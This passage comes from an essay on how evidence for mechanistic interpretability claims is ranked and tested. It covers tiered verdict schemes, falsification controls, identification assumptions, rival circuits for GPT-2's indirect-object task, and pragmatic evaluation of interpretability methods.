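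The Mechanistic Validity page uses yet another division, classing ablation and patching as interventions but placing causal scrubbing and interchange interventions higher, as counterfactuals. An interchange intervention performs the same operation on the network as a patch, since both replace an internal value with one from another input. It is a better test only because the researcher states beforehand which output the hypothesis predicts.

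### Huang's order and the five tiers

Huang proposes a longer ranking for interpretability, which runs from correlation through decodability, intervention effect and specific causal contribution to mechanistic role. The first two belong to Pearl's level of association. The last three distinguish conclusions a researcher might draw after an intervention.

Huang puts the five copying heads in GPT-2 small at the third step. They don't reach the fourth because the harm from ablating them was not reliably specific to copying. For the fifth, Huang would want further evidence about what the heads compute, such as activation patching or a study of how their behaviour depends on the input. Huang usefully states which stronger claims the results don't support, which few papers do.

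Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026, has a more elaborate scheme. Its *Verdicts* describes five tiers, which draw partly on the grading of evidence in clinical medicine. The site's home page and reading guide name no author, so the scheme is best treated as an unsigned proposal rather than a standard the field has adopted.

| Tier | Main evidence required | An example that the site gives |
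|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a testable prediction and a measurement | A probe that predicts grammatical number |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more harm than removing a random set of the same size, and the effect is large | The indirect-object circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient, specific to the behaviour and consistent across some change of prompts, method or random seed | Copy suppression |
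| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new prompts or another model size | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated within scope | The function of every component is known, and a new quantitative prediction has succeeded | A small transformer trained on modular addition |

A claim must meet every condition of a tier to enter it, so its weakest kind of evidence limits how high it can rank. Ten excellent ablations on one set of prompts can't make up for an unreliable metric. Later evidence can move a claim to a lower tier. Two verdicts fall outside the ranking. A claim is "disconfirmed" if its prediction failed or it turned out to be an artefact, and "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several explanations about equally well.

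The weakest-link rule is sensible, since an average could hide a fatal flaw. But the site does not apply its scheme consistently. *The Five Validity Types*, another of its pages, swaps the third and fourth tiers. It also states that no published paper has reached the top tier, but the verdicts page places the work on modular addition there. *Case Study* lists sufficiency among the best-supported properties of the indirect-object circuit, while Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* treats sufficiency as an open question.

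The site also ranks induction heads generously. It credits them with necessity, sufficiency and specificity, but Olsson and colleagues gave their own evidence about large models a much lower grade, and causal scrubbing showed that the simple account of how induction heads work is incomplete. The site's ranking may refer to the narrower claim that these heads complete repeated sequences, but then the site should grade that claim separately from the claim about in-context learning.

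Both schemes also require an intervention effect before a claim can rise, and self-repair can hide that effect. The claim that GPT-2 small's name movers write the answer would probably not meet the second tier's requirement of a large effect, because when a researcher removes those heads, backup heads make up for most of the loss. Yet direct attribution and the test on the heads' weights both support the claim. In practice, a claim can't leave the site's lowest tier without an ablation, although the home page states that the site privileges no method. It would be better to let claims about what a head contributes rise on evidence about direct effects, and to require ablation only for claims about what the model needs.

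Any such scheme also needs thresholds. The site suggests that one way to show specificity is an effect on the target task more than ten times the effect elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a different framework, with five dimensions that include stability and human interpretability. It concedes that its thresholds may have no theoretical basis and that checking all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies.

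### Naming what would falsify a claim

Eftekharizadeh's proposal, from September 2026, has no tiers. Each piece of favourable evidence has to come with a control that could show it to be misleading, and the researcher has to fix that control before seeing the final test results. The control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but carry no information about the variable in question. The evidence for the claim is then the difference between the two effects:

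$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{intervention}) - \Delta(\text{control})$$

Whenever someone moves an activation from one run to another, Eftekharizadeh asks for a comparison with a patch from an unrelated prompt of the same length. In an invented example, a researcher patches a head's output from a prompt about Mary into a prompt about John, and the lead for "Mary" rises by 0.8. If the unrelated patch raises it by 0.6, only the remaining 0.2 is evidence that the head carries the name, because disturbing the head at all accounts for the 0.6.

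Under the rules for interpreting the outcome, a claim that fails its control is "not established", but the model may still use the variable by some untested route. A claim that passes has met a necessary condition, and the researcher still has to check that the intervention and the control changed the network by similar amounts.

That last check mattered in Eftekharizadeh's own experiments. The first three models failed the controls. A fourth passed on one measure, but the real edits and the control edits differed in size, so that difference, rather than the expert opinion reported in the cue, might explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh published both the pass and this problem, and did not revise the criterion afterwards.

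Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, puts even more weight on prediction. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it on held-out models, then intervenes with controls, and finally checks whether the claim generalises. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses statistical error by supplying confidence intervals for claims about interventions. In tests that included indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, this approach showed when there was too little data to support an apparent difference between two methods.

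These proposals are easier than a five-tier verdict to apply to a single head, because each one specifies the next experiment. But they don't specify which alternative explanations a researcher should control for. Eftekharizadeh, for example, found that a random direction with matched geometry was too weak a control only by trying a stronger one as well.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu ask what a researcher has to assume before a successful test supports a causal claim. They distinguish validating a result from identifying a mechanism. A researcher validates a result by showing that something measurable changed, or that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. To identify a mechanism, the researcher needs reasons to think that this result singles out the proposed mechanism.

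Suppose a patch to a name mover lowers the logit difference. Inferring that the head belongs to the mechanism for choosing the name requires three assumptions, which Lin and Liu call circuit completeness, pathway exclusivity and metric sufficiency. The proposed circuit must include every causal route, the patch must not have opened a dormant one, and the logit difference must capture the claimed behaviour. All three can fail in GPT-2 small, because it has backup heads, Makelov and colleagues found a dormant pathway in it, and on some prompts it ranks a third word above both names.

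Repeating the patch on a thousand more prompts would give a more precise effect size but would test none of these assumptions. Lin and Liu want authors to list the assumptions in a separate section, test at least one or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They take this practice from econometrics, where papers normally state the assumptions behind a causal estimate, but they don't ask interpretability researchers to adopt that field's statistical methods.

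To support their case, Lin and Liu audited ten papers they had picked for the purpose, including the indirect-object paper. Only one person coded the papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so with caveats. The other two were critiques of methods.

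Two coders worked separately on a second audit of 30 papers. The table shows their rate of agreement and Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the coders judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the authors disclose their assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether the authors report a test that could falsify the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
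| Whether a validation score stands in for assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, and Lin and Liu call this their robust result. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they could not have seen such a section in the body of a paper. This zero is therefore much weaker evidence than the zero from the first audit. The count of papers in which a validation score stands in for assumptions ranged from 19 to 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

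They interpret the low agreement about disclosure as further support, since clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognise. That may partly explain it, but vague coding rules would also lower agreement, as would asking people to judge a paper's assumptions from its abstract. When another coder went over the 30 records, agreement with the earlier labels on disclosure was close to chance (a kappa of 0.08).

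Lin and Liu also unfairly criticize the indirect-object paper by Wang and colleagues for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways. That concern was first published a year after the paper.

As Lin and Liu say, their distinction between validation and identification doesn't depend on these counts. For research on attention heads, their most useful finding may be the difference between methods. Under the stricter rule, only two of the seven papers on activation patching used a validation score in place of assumptions, but all six papers on sparse autoencoders, which learn to split internal vectors into features, did so. Lin and Liu attribute this difference to published work on misleading patches, which presumably made researchers more careful.

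They anticipate the objection that authors would fill a required section with boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should look for real tests. If trained coders can't agree on what counts as disclosure, reviewers may not be able to do this reliably either, though they would at least have the full paper.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if every ablation comes out as predicted, a different explanation might have predicted the same results. This happened in the toy networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, and the indirect-object circuit has a 13-head alternative.

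Sometimes two explanations name the same components but describe what they compute differently. For example, a network might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A unit inside it holds their sum, and changing the unit changes the answer. One researcher concludes that the network checks whether the sum is odd, another that it checks whether the sum is exactly 1. Both rules give the same answer for every possible sum (0, 1 or 2), so patching in the unit's value from another real input can't distinguish them. Setting the unit to 3 would, but no real input produces a 3, so the network's response might not reveal anything about how it normally works.

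The Mechanistic Validity site calls a published circuit for Python documentation underdetermined for a related reason. The network might track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it might copy from a fixed distance back. According to the site, both explanations fit the patching results, and nobody has run the prompts that would distinguish them.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Nobody can distinguish them without a magnet.

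One reply to the objection is therefore to add a kind of test that distinguishes the rival circuits, and another is to claim only what they share. If five circuits all pass and all contain the same name mover head, a claim about that head withstands the objection, even though a claim for any one circuit does not. The Mechanistic Validity site likewise recommends treating components that different discovery methods agree on as better supported than the rest.

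Researchers can also routinely look for rival circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit and tries it on a toy explanation of the indirect-object task. The explanation passed most items, but the analysis had not been repeated from different starting points, and it had not explored what happens when two components tie for removal. A different starting point or tie-break could lead to a different circuit that works equally well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, circuits that researchers had built into a model met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

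These objections mean that a successful ablation is not conclusive. They do not justify ranking attention patterns or direct attribution above ablation, because those measurements rule out even fewer explanations.

### Knowing that a head matters but not what it does

Very different computations can produce the same ablation effect. Suppose the answer to every test prompt is "Mary", and removing either of two heads lowers the logit difference by 2. One head copies whichever name it attends to, while the other always promotes "Mary". Changing the answer to "Alice" would distinguish them, as would looking at where each head attends and what it writes from there.

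Huang's order allows for this by placing mechanistic role above intervention effect. Establishing a role at the top of the order then requires lower-ranked measurements too, as it did for the name movers. Ranking attention patterns as the weakest evidence is right for judging whether a head matters, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the head does.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that define when a description of a network is good enough. Roughly, the description has to approximate what each part of the network computes, as well as the final output, and the descriptions of the parts have to fit together into a description of the whole. They applied the axioms to an existing study and to a transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Both cases involve tasks far more constrained than processing ordinary text.

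*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a 2026 forum post, expresses doubt that any formal test can be enough on its own. Its author had contributed to a more precise alternative to activation patching, but came to think that precision was irrelevant because someone still has to judge whether the change to the network means what the researcher thinks it means. In the example with Mary and Alice, a person decided that "the name" was the variable to change.

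The objection is right that researchers can never eliminate this judgement, but they can test it. If a head copies names, for example, it should copy unfamiliar names and stop when the prompt contains no names. A wrong choice of variable will often lead to a failed prediction. If two choices make all the same predictions, they belong to one equivalence class, and the dispute between them makes no difference until someone finds a prompt for which their predictions differ.

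### Judging evidence by its use

Another response is to stop looking for the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic proposal, published by Nanda and colleagues in 2025, in which researchers choose a measurable task that would bring them closer to an ultimate goal if they succeeded at it, and judge methods by how well they perform on that task. Internal scores would not determine whether a method was making progress.

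Under this standard, the order of the three measurements depends on the task, and it doesn't matter whether a method has found "the mechanism". Someone who wants to delete heads to save compute should trust joint ablation, since it measures the effect of deleting them together. Someone who needs to find a suspicious head quickly among thousands might prefer direct attribution, if it flags the right heads often enough.

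The proposal rests on a good argument, which Joshi and colleagues accept. Interpretability methods can score well on measures such as reconstruction error without finding anything that corresponds to the network's own structure, but they are less likely to succeed at a practical task by accident.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative only if it carries over to the situation people care about. Interventions often fail to carry over. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that stop working when the kind of text changes. If several internal explanations would work for the practice task but only some would work for the real one, the researcher needs a way to rule out the others. Researchers with a practical aim therefore still face the problem of identification.

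A pragmatist can answer that more varied practice tasks will expose many of these failures without a theory of identification. This works when researchers can collect examples of the situations that matter. It works less well for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. In those cases, some understanding of why a method works would help researchers predict when it will stop working.

Joshi and colleagues have not yet shown that their framework supplies such predictions. They argue that it explains known failures but concede that it has yet to be tested on future ones. Until it is, a pragmatist has little reason to accept that stating assumptions makes a method more reliable, though it does make it easier to see which one to check when the method fails.
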